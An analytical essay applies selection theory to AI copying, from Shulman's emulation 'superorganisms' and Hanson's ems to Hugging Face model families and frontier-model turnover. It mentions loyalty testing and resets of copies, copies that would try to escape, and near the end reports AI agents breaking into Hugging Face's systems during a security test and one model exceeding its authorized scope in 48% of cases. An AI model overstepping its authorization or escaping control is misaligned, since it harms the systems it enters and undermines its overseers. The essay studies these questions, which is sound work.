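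### Replicators that cannot mutate

The Foresight Institute published safety guidelines in 2000 for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Under one guideline, any machine able to copy itself would carry an encrypted blueprint, so that a single copying error would turn the whole blueprint into noise. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky used this proposal to argue that replication does not guarantee evolution.

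When an organism's DNA changes slightly, the organism often still works, and its offspring inherit the change. If one bit of an encrypted blueprint changes, machines can no longer build from it. If a machine instead makes a mistake while assembling a copy from an intact blueprint, the copy may be faulty, but it passes on the original blueprint without the fault. Neither kind of error starts a line of slightly different machines, so the trait hardly varies, and its covariance with fitness in the Price equation stays near zero through thousands of generations. Encryption would also prevent the failure in Bostrom's nanobot example, where a mutation in the nanobot's code disables its shut-off circuit, because the mutated code would no longer decrypt.

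Some errors could still get through. Yudkowsky calls them "prions", after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A robot arm that lacks one atom might build copies with the same defect, even though the blueprint is perfect. He imagines a defect that lets the machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The faster type would need about 42,000 years to go from 1% of the population to 99%. But the descendants of a single machine, doubling every 1,000 seconds, would outnumber the atoms in the visible universe after about three days. The machines would run out of material long before the faster type became common. Selection would then stop unless old machines died and made room for new ones.

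A commenter under the post objected that unencrypted machines would probably outcompete encrypted ones, which have to keep decrypting their instructions and cannot adapt to new hazards. Yudkowsky's argument is about errors within one design, so it does not address this competition between two designs. Exact copying gives no protection there, because the design that leaves more copies still gains its full advantage.

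Weights are easy to protect in a similar way. Before running a copy, a computer can calculate a short fingerprint of the file and reject it if the fingerprint differs from the original's. Another commenter suggested such a check for nanomachines. The reply was that an error might disable the check and leave the machine working, whereas a machine with broken decryption cannot build anything. Both methods guard against accidental changes, but neither stops someone who can read the file from changing it on purpose.

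### One mind, tested and saved

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers how exact copying would affect minds. An emulation is software that models a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would, and so can do that person's work. The argument does not depend on whether the emulation has experiences. Shulman made the same argument about intelligent software in general in a January 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

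Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members each accept deletion for the group's shared aims. Such a group could start from one person. Its managers would save the emulation, put copies through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect the software directly to check its loyalties. The results apply to every copy that starts from the same file, so even a very expensive test costs little per worker. A flaw that the tests miss will also be in every copy. This happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made it flatter ChatGPT's users.

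Once a copy starts work, its experiences may change its values. Shulman proposes deleting it after a limited time and starting a fresh copy from the saved file. Suppose 1% of copies lose the tested values each day. If new copies always come from ones that are already running, about 2.6% of the population still has those values after a year. If every copy instead starts each morning from the saved file, 99% have them every evening, however many years pass.

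Deletion also makes the group more productive. People work far better at some times than others, so a manager could save an emulation at its best moment and start a fresh copy for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. The group could also teach the same skill to thousands of copies in different ways, or alter their software, then keep the best result and delete the rest. But emulations that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

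It is less obvious why an emulation of a human being would agree to this. Some people agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that what matters in survival is continuity of memory and character. For them, being deleted and replaced by last night's copy might be no worse than waking up with no memory of a party. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. As he notes, the question was about a successor. It did not cover a copy already living its own life, so the survey is weak evidence that emulations would die for one another.

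Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death for a country. Even a selfish emulation has a reason to make its copies loyal to each other. If it cares equally about two future copies of itself, it will want each of them to care about the other. And the group needs very few willing people, because one of them can be copied to fill any number of posts.

Shulman expected these advantages to determine who survives in an unregulated market. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, someone can profit by running another copy. The extra copies push wages down and hardware rents up until they are equal, and then a group that is even modestly more productive can outbid the others for computers. A loyal group can also limit its own numbers. If customers could copy an improved emulation without paying, its developer would earn little from the improvement. Members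 who share the group's aims would refuse to make unauthorized copies, which keeps the price of their work up without court enforcement.

In this argument, exact copying preserves a design's motives and also helps the design win. But the advantage comes from the copies' willingness to be deleted, which is compatible with almost any goal. Copies of a maximizer would accept deletion as readily as copies of a satisficer if they were maximizing the group's success and did not care about their own survival. Exact copying would therefore protect an unbounded design as well as a bounded one.

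### Control, drift and rent

The developer has to control who makes copies. Shulman expected unprecedented incentives for piracy, because emulated labour would be a much larger share of business costs than any software is today. A thief with the file could use the same methods of testing and training to produce versions loyal to the thief. The Foresight Institute intended its encryption partly to discourage piracy. A later version of its guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein 2006), describes a stricter arrangement called a broadcast architecture. The machine stores no instructions and builds only what an encrypted transmission specifies, so whoever controls the transmitter controls the copying. An AI company has similar control when it keeps the weights on its own servers and customers only send in requests.

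Running copies must also keep the tested values, but resetting them erases what they have learned. Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that copies adapt to their particular jobs and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A lawyer and an engineer who both restart from a common file lose their training, while saving them separately leaves the group with two minds to test. Shulman allows new versions to be saved after a copy has learned something, but any of these could contain altered values along with the new skill. Hanson also doubted that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. If they can't, changes in them would be hard to detect and remove. Current language models avoid part of this problem because their weights normally stay fixed while they run, though an agent that keeps notes between tasks can still change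 its behaviour.

Finally, each copy has to pay for its hardware. Suppose a bounded agent's work is worth £1.00 an hour and a rival's is worth £1.20.

| Hardware rent per hour | Bounded copy's profit | Rival copy's profit |
|---|---|---|
| £0.50 | £0.50 | £0.70 |
| £1.00 | £0.00 | £0.20 |
| £1.20 | −£0.20 | £0.00 |

At a rent of 50p both agents make money, and both developers can add copies. Their demand for computers raises the rent. When it reaches £1.20, a developer who keeps running a million bounded copies loses £200,000 an hour, or about £1.75 billion a year. The copies' perfect fidelity to the original design does not reduce this loss. The developer needs outside money or customers who will pay extra for a bounded agent.

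### Selection between groups

When groups of identical copies compete, selection acts on the groups. No copy can spread at the expense of others in its group by having different aims, so every difference in fitness is between groups. A group whose members leave more copies displaces its rivals as fast as a type of individual agent with the same advantage would. Biologists usually expect selection between groups to be weak, because selfish members spread inside each group and wear away the differences between groups. This does not happen in groups of identical copies, so selection between them can be unusually strong.

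Selection among groups also runs out of variation quickly. Choosing one winner from eight groups takes three bits of selection, and afterwards everyone is a copy of the same mind. Further selection needs new variants, and Shulman expected competition to force groups to create them. If a small gain in productivity lets a group expand enormously, and falling behind leaves it unable to pay its rent, groups will be under pressure to adopt software changes that raise output but might cause insanity or alter values. A group that had tested one mind thoroughly might have to replace it with another that it had tested less. So although copying can keep motives stable, competition might still lead groups to change them. Shulman warned that, over time, the population might contain nothing that earlier people would have valued.

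Shulman thought the groups might escape this by forming a "singleton" to end the competition. The term is Bostrom's, for a single global authority that can control such pressures. To enforce a treaty, each side would contribute copies of its own people to joint inspection teams. Every member could raise the alarm independently, and regular resets would keep the inspectors from using what they had learned against the country they inspected. He acknowledged that the same stable copies could staff a permanent dictatorship.

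In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman extend the claim about stability beyond emulations, arguing that artificial general intelligence would make it technologically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of values perfectly and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values for at least millions of years. But a bounded design would still have to survive any competition that came before such an institution existed.

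Hanson thought Shulman had overestimated how far shared values would spread. He argued that in evolution and in human organizations, values are more alike within a team than within a nation, and that keeping them alike gets harder as a group grows. He thought property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains more easily. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay its way. Hanson conceded that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that this would help them coordinate a little better. But he saw no reason for such a group to grow until it covered the world.

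### Hanson's thousand clans

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy of emulations, or "ems", in which competition determines whose mind gets copied. He assumes competitive markets, little regulation, and emulations that can be altered only through a limited set of tweaks. All the copies of one original human form a clan. By the time employers can choose among scans of 1,000 people and 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages have fallen to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans.

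Hanson's ems accept short lives without special devotion to a superorganism. According to the book's *Introduction*, most ems at any moment are "spurs", copies that do a task lasting a few hours and then end or retire to a much slower speed. They see ending as a choice about whether to remember the task. Em society may double its output every month or so, mostly by adding more ems. It also eliminates less productive workers and practices faster than today's economy does.

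The copying is as exact as in Shulman's account, but the minds that spread are whichever ones the labour market rewards. Choosing 1,000 people from the roughly 7.4 billion alive in 2016 takes about 23 bits of selection, far more than the handful Yudkowsky attributes to bankruptcy among firms. This selection doesn't require anyone to design a new mind. The people selected are able and conscientious, love their work and spend at least half their waking hours on it. They are not necessarily maximizers, since a spur that does a specified job well and then stops could meet the definition of a bounded-aim design.

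The economist Bryan Caplan, writing in Econlib (2016), thought Hanson had misjudged which people would be copied. He argued that employers who copy so few people would choose the most "robot-like" ones, humble workaholics who serve without complaint and have almost no personal life. He concluded that most of Hanson's details would turn out roughly the opposite. No em economy exists to test either view, and Hanson calls his own conclusions "educated and often weak guesses".

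Both men expect selection to favour minds that are useful to whoever pays for the hardware. Caplan's candidates would at least be easy to direct, but that does not make their aims bounded, because a docile worker goes as far as its employer wants. If wages barely cover the rent on the hardware, an employer who tells the worker to stop at a good enough result may be unable to keep it running.

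## Modified copies: model families on Hugging Face

Shulman's argument depends on a group keeping control of its file, but many developers of AI models give theirs away. A model has open weights when its maker lets anyone download, run and change them. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted about 2.67 million such models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, as of 28 February 2026. People make every copy there for their own reasons, and nobody sets a common standard, so some commentators compare open weights to an ecosystem rather than a breeder's stock.

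A developer can make a new model from an existing one in four ways:

| Kind of copy | What the developer does | Number in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data, which changes its weights | 243,502 |
| Adapter | Leaves the weights alone and trains a small add-on | 270,177 |
| Quantized copy | Stores the same weights less precisely, to save memory | 124,908 |
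| Merge | Combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without training | 14,455 |

The counts come from *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which also reports 61,386 base models, the models at the root of a family. A quantized copy usually behaves much like its parent. Fine-tuning can deliberately change a model's behaviour, and it is the closest of the four to inheritance with modification. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) likens merging to sexual reproduction because a merge has two or more parents.

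### Family resemblance

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models and traced which models were derived from which. A fine-tuned model's record can include a tag identifying the model its developer started from, and linking each model to its parent produces a family tree. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 children, of which 13 are quantized copies and only two have children of their own. A few lines in other families run to nearly 40 generations.

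Each model's record lists such things as its licence, languages, task and software library. The researchers treated this text as the model's DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each record, gave less weight to terms that appear in most records, and calculated a similarity between 0 and 1. They used only fine-tunes for this, because other kinds of derivative seldom have derivatives of their own.

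Related models were much more alike than models picked at random, so these traits meet Godfrey-Smith's modest standard for inheritance. But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, which is the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. If a record had 100 entries and each child changed ten of them at random, a child would match its parent on 90 entries and its sibling on only about 81. Siblings are probably more alike because developers who fine-tune the same model tend to make the same changes. If the comparison included the tag that names a model's parent, that could also explain part of the effect, since siblings share that tag and their parent lacks it.

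Many of the changes run in one direction. About 15% of fine-tuned models have a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fit a single ordering, roughly from restrictive licences such as Google's Gemma licence to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0. Some of the new licences may breach the terms of the old ones. The listed task changes in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit one ordering. Developers also list fewer languages for a child than for its parent, usually keeping English. A parent's model card, the page that documents it, is about twice as long as its child's.

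Laufer and colleagues interpret these drifts as responses to environmental pressure, such as market demand for English-language products. Such pressure need not be selection, because a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Finding selection for permissive licences would require checking whether permissively licensed models have more descendants than others. A developer can also change the licence tag in a few seconds without touching the weights, so the records can change quickly while the models' behaviour changes very little.

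### Which models leave descendants

Most models on Hugging Face have no descendants. Wei and colleagues found that the number of direct derivatives per model roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 1.92, so models with 1,000 derivatives are about 83 times rarer than models with 100. The largest group of connected families holds 44% of the models in Wei and colleagues' network. Downloads are concentrated too. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that 2,875 models accounted for half of all downloads between June 2020 and August 2025.

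The leading families have changed quickly, though. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models and the fine-tunes and adapters built on them. Models from the French company Mistral were the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024 and later fell to 11%. Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Over those 25 months, the odds that a new derivative descended from Qwen grew about 220-fold, or a growth gap of about 2.6 a year. That is close to the gap of 3 at which one type of firm would replace another in about three years.

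By August 2026 Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the site, 2.6 times Meta's total, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000.

Performance alone may not explain which models have the most derivatives. Lambert and Brand note that the best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones in public rankings in late 2024, and they argue that a small lead in performance can create a large lead in adoption, because users tend to pick the best model. But heavy use doesn't necessarily lead to many derivatives. In June 2025, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek handled about three-quarters of the open-model traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, but DeepSeek never had a comparable share of derivatives. Llama had dropped out of OpenRouter's monthly top ten by August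 2025, yet it remained the base for about a tenth of new derivatives.

Size probably explains much of this. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and few people have the hardware to fine-tune it. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. Qwen comes in many small sizes, and Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* attributes its spread to its range of sizes and tasks, its frequent updates and its repeated reuse as a component. The role of licences is less clear. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's popularity partly to its permissive licence, while Laufer and colleagues class the Llama licences among the more restrictive ones.

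Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more directly whether people choose the best model. They ran more than 2,000 models on the same questions and compared fine-tunes only with others in the same family, so that a better model would cost no more to run. In every family they found rarely downloaded models that beat the popular ones. One obscure descendant of Llama 3.1 8B answered 96.0% of a set of maths problems correctly, compared with 83.2% for the best popular version.

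More than 90% of these "hidden gems" had no documentation of what they were good at, so users had little chance of finding them. For general work, however, the popular choice was sometimes nearly as good. In the Qwen 7B family, the best overall gain was less than one percentage point. Some of the larger gains may also come from fine-tuning on problems similar to those in the test, which might not help users with other work.

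Wu and colleagues studied the documentation of 66,909 models. Model cards for the most downloaded tenth had a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the least downloaded four-fifths, and had more code examples and links to papers. A statistical model given 26 such features ranked a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time, and card length contributed most. This doesn't show that longer cards cause downloads, because a well-known company is likely to write a long card and would attract users anyway. The features included whether a model's record had any test results, but not how good those results were.

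Download counts are only a rough guide to fitness. Automated software repeatedly downloads some old models without anyone using them, while a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. Longpre and colleagues reduced the first problem by counting only downloads within a year of a model's release.

Being the official base model seems to matter in itself. Wei and colleagues took every derivative that had derivatives of its own and looked at what developers built in the 90 days after its release. Let X be the number of new models built on the derivative alone, Z the number built on its parent alone, and Y the number built on both. Their index is then approximately

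(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

which is 1 if developers moved entirely to the newer model and −1 if they all stayed with its parent. The average was −0.53, and the most common value was close to −1. Only 29,286 models qualified for the calculation, so fewer than one derivative in twenty had left any derivative at all. Even a useful modification therefore seldom becomes the starting point for the next one. Yudkowsky required long lines of descent before selection could build anything complex, and most lines on Hugging Face stop after one step.

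### Winners without merit

A few huge families can appear even if all the base models are equally good. *Random copying in space* (2011) illustrates random copying with baby names. At each step, someone copies a randomly chosen instance of a name, and the copy replaces another random instance. Names still rise and fall in popularity by chance.

Suppose two equally good base models have one derivative each, and every new developer picks an existing derivative at random and uses the same base. The base with more derivatives is then more likely to gain the next one, even if it got ahead by luck. In the long run, every split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one base ends up with more than 90% of the derivatives.

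When there are many models, the same process is called preferential attachment. Barabási and Albert showed that it produces a power law, as *Economic Networks* (2022) describes. Outside technology, *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) reports that Hahn and Bentley found a power law in a century of American baby names and could explain it by random copying.

The sizes of model families on Hugging Face are roughly what random copying would produce. About one model in eleven in Wei and colleagues' network is a base model. If one new model in eleven starts its own family and each of the others uses the same base as a randomly chosen earlier derivative, the number of derivatives per base follows a power law with an exponent of 1 + 1/(1 − 1/11), or 2.1. This is not far from the 1.92 they measured. Under different assumptions, *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (2017) derives an exponent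 of 1.5 for one neutral model, with a sharp drop among the very largest families. It also warns that looking only at the most popular variants can mislead, so any study limited to well-known models should be read with caution.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, fit a growth curve to the number of fine-tunes in each model family, using three parameters, one of which they call "relative fitness". But they estimate relative fitness from the family's growth, so it cannot also explain why the family grew.

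Changes in share over time are more informative than a snapshot. Suppose a base model has 1% of 10,000 existing derivatives. If developers copy at random from the accumulated total, each new derivative changes the shares so little that the model will almost certainly end with between 0.7% and 1.3%. Qwen's rise from 1% to 69% is very hard to explain this way. Something led developers to prefer it, but the cause can't be identified from the rise alone, because better scores, more sizes and frequent releases all came from the same company at about the same time.

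Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the models developers chose with all the models available on the same day. *Time evolution of the hierarchical networks between PubMed MeSH terms* (2019) describes a test of this kind for networks in general. If benchmark scores made no difference, the chosen models would have the same distribution of scores as the available ones. Researchers would need to compare models with similar numbers of existing derivatives, because otherwise they could mistake an effect of popularity for an effect of quality.

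It would also have to allow for developers who choose the leading model more often than its share would predict. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026), a study of the names popes have chosen, represents this tendency by a number β, which is above 1 when people favour common names and below 1 when they avoid them. An experiment would give clearer evidence. A company could release the same weights under its own name and under an unknown one, and count the derivatives of each.

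### Unrecorded aims

The records on Hugging Face cover licences, languages, tasks, file formats, sizes, documentation, downloads and parentage. Kahana and colleagues added scores for correct answers. None of these studies measures how bounded a model's aims are, so they can't show whether maximizers leave more descendants than satisficers. A maths test score, for example, doesn't show whether the model, acting as an agent, would stop searching once it found an acceptable flight to Lisbon.

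There is some evidence that fine-tuned models keep traits from their parent models. Wei and colleagues mention work that traces models' undocumented ancestry from how they function, which would be impossible if fine-tuning erased everything a model got from its parent. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that when a maker publishes neither data nor code, its design decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. If a base model normally stops at a good enough result, its descendants may well do the same unless someone trains them otherwise.

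Anyone with the weights and some computing power can easily fine-tune a model to pursue its goal harder. How often developers do this is unknown. In the Price equation example, changing the aims of one copy in six cancelled the maximizers' advantage. Developers change a model's licence nearly that often, and its task more often. If they changed aims at such rates, and mostly in one direction, their choices could matter more than any difference in fitness. Maximizers could then become common even if they left no more descendants than bounded models.

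Few derivatives have descendants, so a single altered model would probably not lead to a long line of further derivatives. It could still spread if thousands of people ran it as an agent without modifying it, but Hugging Face would record only some downloads.

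## Frontier releases from 2023 to 2026: how fast one model replaces another

Developers keep the weights of the strongest commercial models on their own servers and sell access to the outputs. Only the developer can copy, retrain or withdraw such a model, so these "frontier" models belong to a breeder setting. They also replace one another much faster than the firms in the economists' models do, so they are a good test of how much selection happens before the environment changes.

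### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then passed it, becoming the first of 17 leaders between February 2024 and June 2026. These 17 led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

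Very little selection can happen in seven weeks. Suppose the leading model is a maximizer, all its rivals are bounded, and its lead gives it a growth gap of 3 a year. At that rate, one type of firm would replace another in about three years.

| Length of the lead | Maximizer's share, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median since GPT-4) | 60% | 1.5% |
| 98 days (o1) | 69% | 2.2% |
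| 352 days (GPT-4) | 95% | 15% |

The maximizer would need a gap of about 69 a year to go from 1% to 99% in seven weeks, which means doubling its odds roughly every four days.

Some of the leads may not be real, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, and sometimes revises old scores. In the data used to count the 17 leaders, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. In a later Epoch analysis, which uses data from 1 September, Fable 5 leads by 162.5 to 161.7, but the margins of error are several times larger than that difference. Epoch says that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

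On the later figures, Fable 5 led for about twelve weeks, until newer models passed it in early September. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 162. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points above Claude Fable 5.2 in OpenAI's own results on a test of multi-step professional assignments. The comparison is a little uneven, because Fable's score leaves out nine of the 122 tasks.

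Who leads also depends on the test. Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gives Astra 61 points on a general index in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. Two buyers looking for the best model in September could reasonably have chosen different ones, and a gap that favors different models for different buyers adds up to less than 3 a year.

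### Continuing or restarting the contest

A short lead matters less if the next leader has the same aims. If all 17 leaders had been maximizers with the same advantage over bounded rivals, maximizers would have gone from 1% of the market to about 90% in a little over two years. Changing models every seven weeks would not have affected this, because each new maximizer would have built on the market share the last one had gained.

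Now suppose a coin toss had decided whether each new leader was a maximizer or a bounded agent. The maximizers' share would start at 50%, and each lead would shift its log odds by the same amount, up for a maximizer and down for a bounded agent. After 17 leads, the share would lie between 23% and 77% in two cases out of three. The correlation between the aims of successive leaders determines which of the two scenarios is closer to the truth.

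General capability clearly carries over from one leading model to the next. In Epoch's later analysis, the top score has risen almost linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year, through 13 record holders from three companies. All three companies are trying to raise it, so a new leader usually starts from the old one's level and goes further. No comparable series exists for how hard models pursue their goals.

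The leading developer changed less often than the leading model. Of the 12 changes of leader from o1-mini in September 2024 to Fable 5 in June 2026, seven replaced one OpenAI model with another. If a company keeps training its agents to push hard, selection could accumulate on the company even though no single model lasts. With a gap of 3 a year, its type of agent would need about a year to go from half the market to 95%. A company releasing at OpenAI's recent pace would put out more than six models in that time, and all of them would need to have the same aims.

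### Copying a file, training a successor and changing supplier

"AI moves fast" can refer to three different processes, and only the fastest of them is close to free.

Copying a model takes minutes. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in nine minutes. The sizes of the leading closed models aren't usually disclosed, but even a model ten times larger than R1 would take only an hour and a half.

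A successor takes much longer to arrive. OpenAI released nine numbered models between GPT-5 in August 2025 and November 2026, according to Epoch's release dates with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra added. The intervals between them ranged from four to fourteen weeks, with a median of eight. Anthropic released seven models in its Opus line between May 2025 and July 2026, at a median interval of about ten weeks. Training a model may take longer than the interval between releases, since a company can work on several models at once.

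Some of these replacements had little to do with higher scores. GPT-5.1 followed GPT-5 after 14 weeks and scored 149.6 on Epoch's index, against 150.0 for GPT-5. The difference is too small to mean anything, but the example shows that a developer can retire a model, or move customers off it, even when its replacement doesn't score higher.

A rival that wants the same capability has to train its own model. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared the best open-weight and closed models on Epoch AI's index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. Their October 2025 comparison had found a three-month lag. Models small enough for a personal computer take longer to catch up. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a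 year or less, and inferred that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability.

In Dutta and Radner's model, owners who don't maximize profit can survive as long as rivals need time to copy the best technology. For frontier AI models, that time is about four months, which is much longer than copying a file takes but short for most industries. This lag also limits how long a developer can control how people use a given level of capability. Once an open model matches a closed one, anyone with enough hardware can fine-tune the open model to pursue goals more aggressively. They would still be starting from a different model than the closed one, with whatever aims its own developer gave it.

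The speed at which customers change supplier is the hardest of the three to establish, because developers publish little about who leaves them and for which rival. Epoch's record ranks models by test scores and does not count users. The missing figure matters because it affects how many customers a model gains while it leads. Suppose a tenth of all customers reconsider their supplier each month, and all of them pick the current leader. A model that leads for seven weeks would then gain about 16% of the customers it didn't already have. GPT-4, which led for 352 days, would have gained about 70%. If customers reconsider only once every few years, most leads end before they have much effect on the market.

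Evidence on how fast one model replaces another is scattered and points in both directions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the makers of the coding agent Devin, who were adding the new model on the day of release. But OpenAI chose that testimonial, and adding one model does not mean dropping another. Traffic on OpenRouter also shifted quickly in 2025, when Llama fell out of the monthly top ten. However, a programmer who uses OpenRouter can switch models by editing a line of code, and a company that has trained its staff on one product and connected it to its records will probably switch more slowly.

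One model often replaces another without any customer changing supplier. OpenAI planned to give Astra to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days of launch, so those subscribers could switch models without choosing to. This makes turnover inside a company's customer base far faster than turnover between companies. It also weakens the link between success and copying, because the developer moves its subscribers before it knows whether they prefer the new model. But in August 2025, enough subscribers objected to losing GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back.

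Other customers have reasons to stay with a model that isn't the leader. OpenAI launched Astra at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol per unit of text, and Artificial Analysis found no gain on its general index. OpenAI has kept both lines going. It says GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on one coding test, at about a fifth of the cost per task, and that many of its employees try Sol first. A model can therefore have many running copies without ever having led an index.

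### Copies compete for hardware

Hardware limits how many copies of R1 can run at once, however many times the file is duplicated. To run the model, an operator has to hold all 671 gigabytes in the memory of specialized chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill most of five chips, and each conversation needs some additional memory. Operators usually run such a model on a server with eight chips, each drawing up to 700 watts. A site that supplied 100 megawatts to chips alone could power fewer than 18,000 of these servers at full draw.

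Prices give a rough idea of what this hardware is worth, although they include the developer's margin and may be set below cost to attract customers. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists Astra at $10 per million tokens the customer sends and $50 per million the model produces. Running the general index on Astra cost $3,013, or $1.67 a task. A million similar tasks would cost a customer $1.67 million, while copying the weights would cost next to nothing. Subscribers face the same scarcity through usage limits. IBTimes UK notes that these limits apply even to paid plans, and that subscribers reach them later if the model produces fewer tokens.

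Running more copies of one model usually means running fewer of another, at least until the developer gets more chips. This fits selection theory's account of competition, in which types displace each other only when they can't all expand freely. Developers also have a reason to withdraw old models that still have satisfied users, because those models take up memory that new ones could use.

The shortage of hardware may favour bounded agents. Suppose a maximizer takes three minutes of computing to find a traveller a flight worth £1.20 to the company running it, and a bounded agent takes one minute to find one worth £1.00. The maximizer earns 40p per minute of hardware and the bounded agent £1.00. If hardware is the limit and there are enough travellers, the company earns more by running bounded agents, even though each customer gets a slightly worse result. Maximizers have the advantage if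 customers are scarce and chips are idle, or if only the best answer has any value, as in winning a lawsuit.

Developers already compete on this kind of efficiency. When Artificial Analysis tested coding agents, Astra used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol and a fifth as many as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra outscores GPT-6 Astra on professional assignments at less than a third of the cost, and that it costs about 5% as much per task as Fable 5.2. These comparisons show that using less effort can be a selling point. They don't show that a model's aims are bounded, since it may use fewer tokens because it has become better at finding the shortest way to an extreme result.

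Users can also adjust a model's effort without changing its weights. Artificial Analysis tested Astra at several effort levels, and OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra at its "xhigh" setting with Fable 5.2 at "max". A low setting restricts how much the model reasons before it acts. This limits one way of pursuing a goal hard but doesn't change the goal. To that extent, how hard an agent works can be set for each running copy, and selection between weight files would not remove the low settings.

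### What a successor inherits

A new running copy of a model has exactly the same weights as the old one, but a new model has different weights, whether its developer trains it from scratch or continues training from an earlier model's weights. Similarities between a model and its successor come partly from any reused weights and partly from the company's reused data and practice tasks, its written specification of how a model should behave, and the people who decide which results to reward. Developers also use existing models to write training examples and grade answers, so a successor can pick up a model's habits without reusing any of its weights.

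This brings back Yudkowsky's point that nobody can copy a firm's leading people. Exact copying seemed to have removed that difficulty, because an AI model's character is in its file, but the next model's character depends on what its developer's staff decide. At each release, they may keep a bounded design because they like it or drop it because a rival is ahead.

A test of OpenAI's recent models provides a rare measurement of something close to boundedness. After some of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, released eight weeks after Sol, did so in 0% of cases.

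If GPT-6 Astra counts as GPT-5.6 Sol's only successor, the whole drop falls under the transmission term of the Price equation, because with one parent there are no differences between parents in the number of copies. The figures need some caution because OpenAI designed and ran the test and published the result in an advertisement for the new model. It may also have trained Astra on similar situations, in which case the model could still exceed its authority in unfamiliar ones. Even so, a difference of 48 points suggests that a developer can change this trait a lot from one release to the next.

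OpenAI trained another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but decided in late September not to release it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". GPT-6.1 Astra may have been better at its work than the model already on sale, but its fitness in the market was zero because customers never got to choose it. OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

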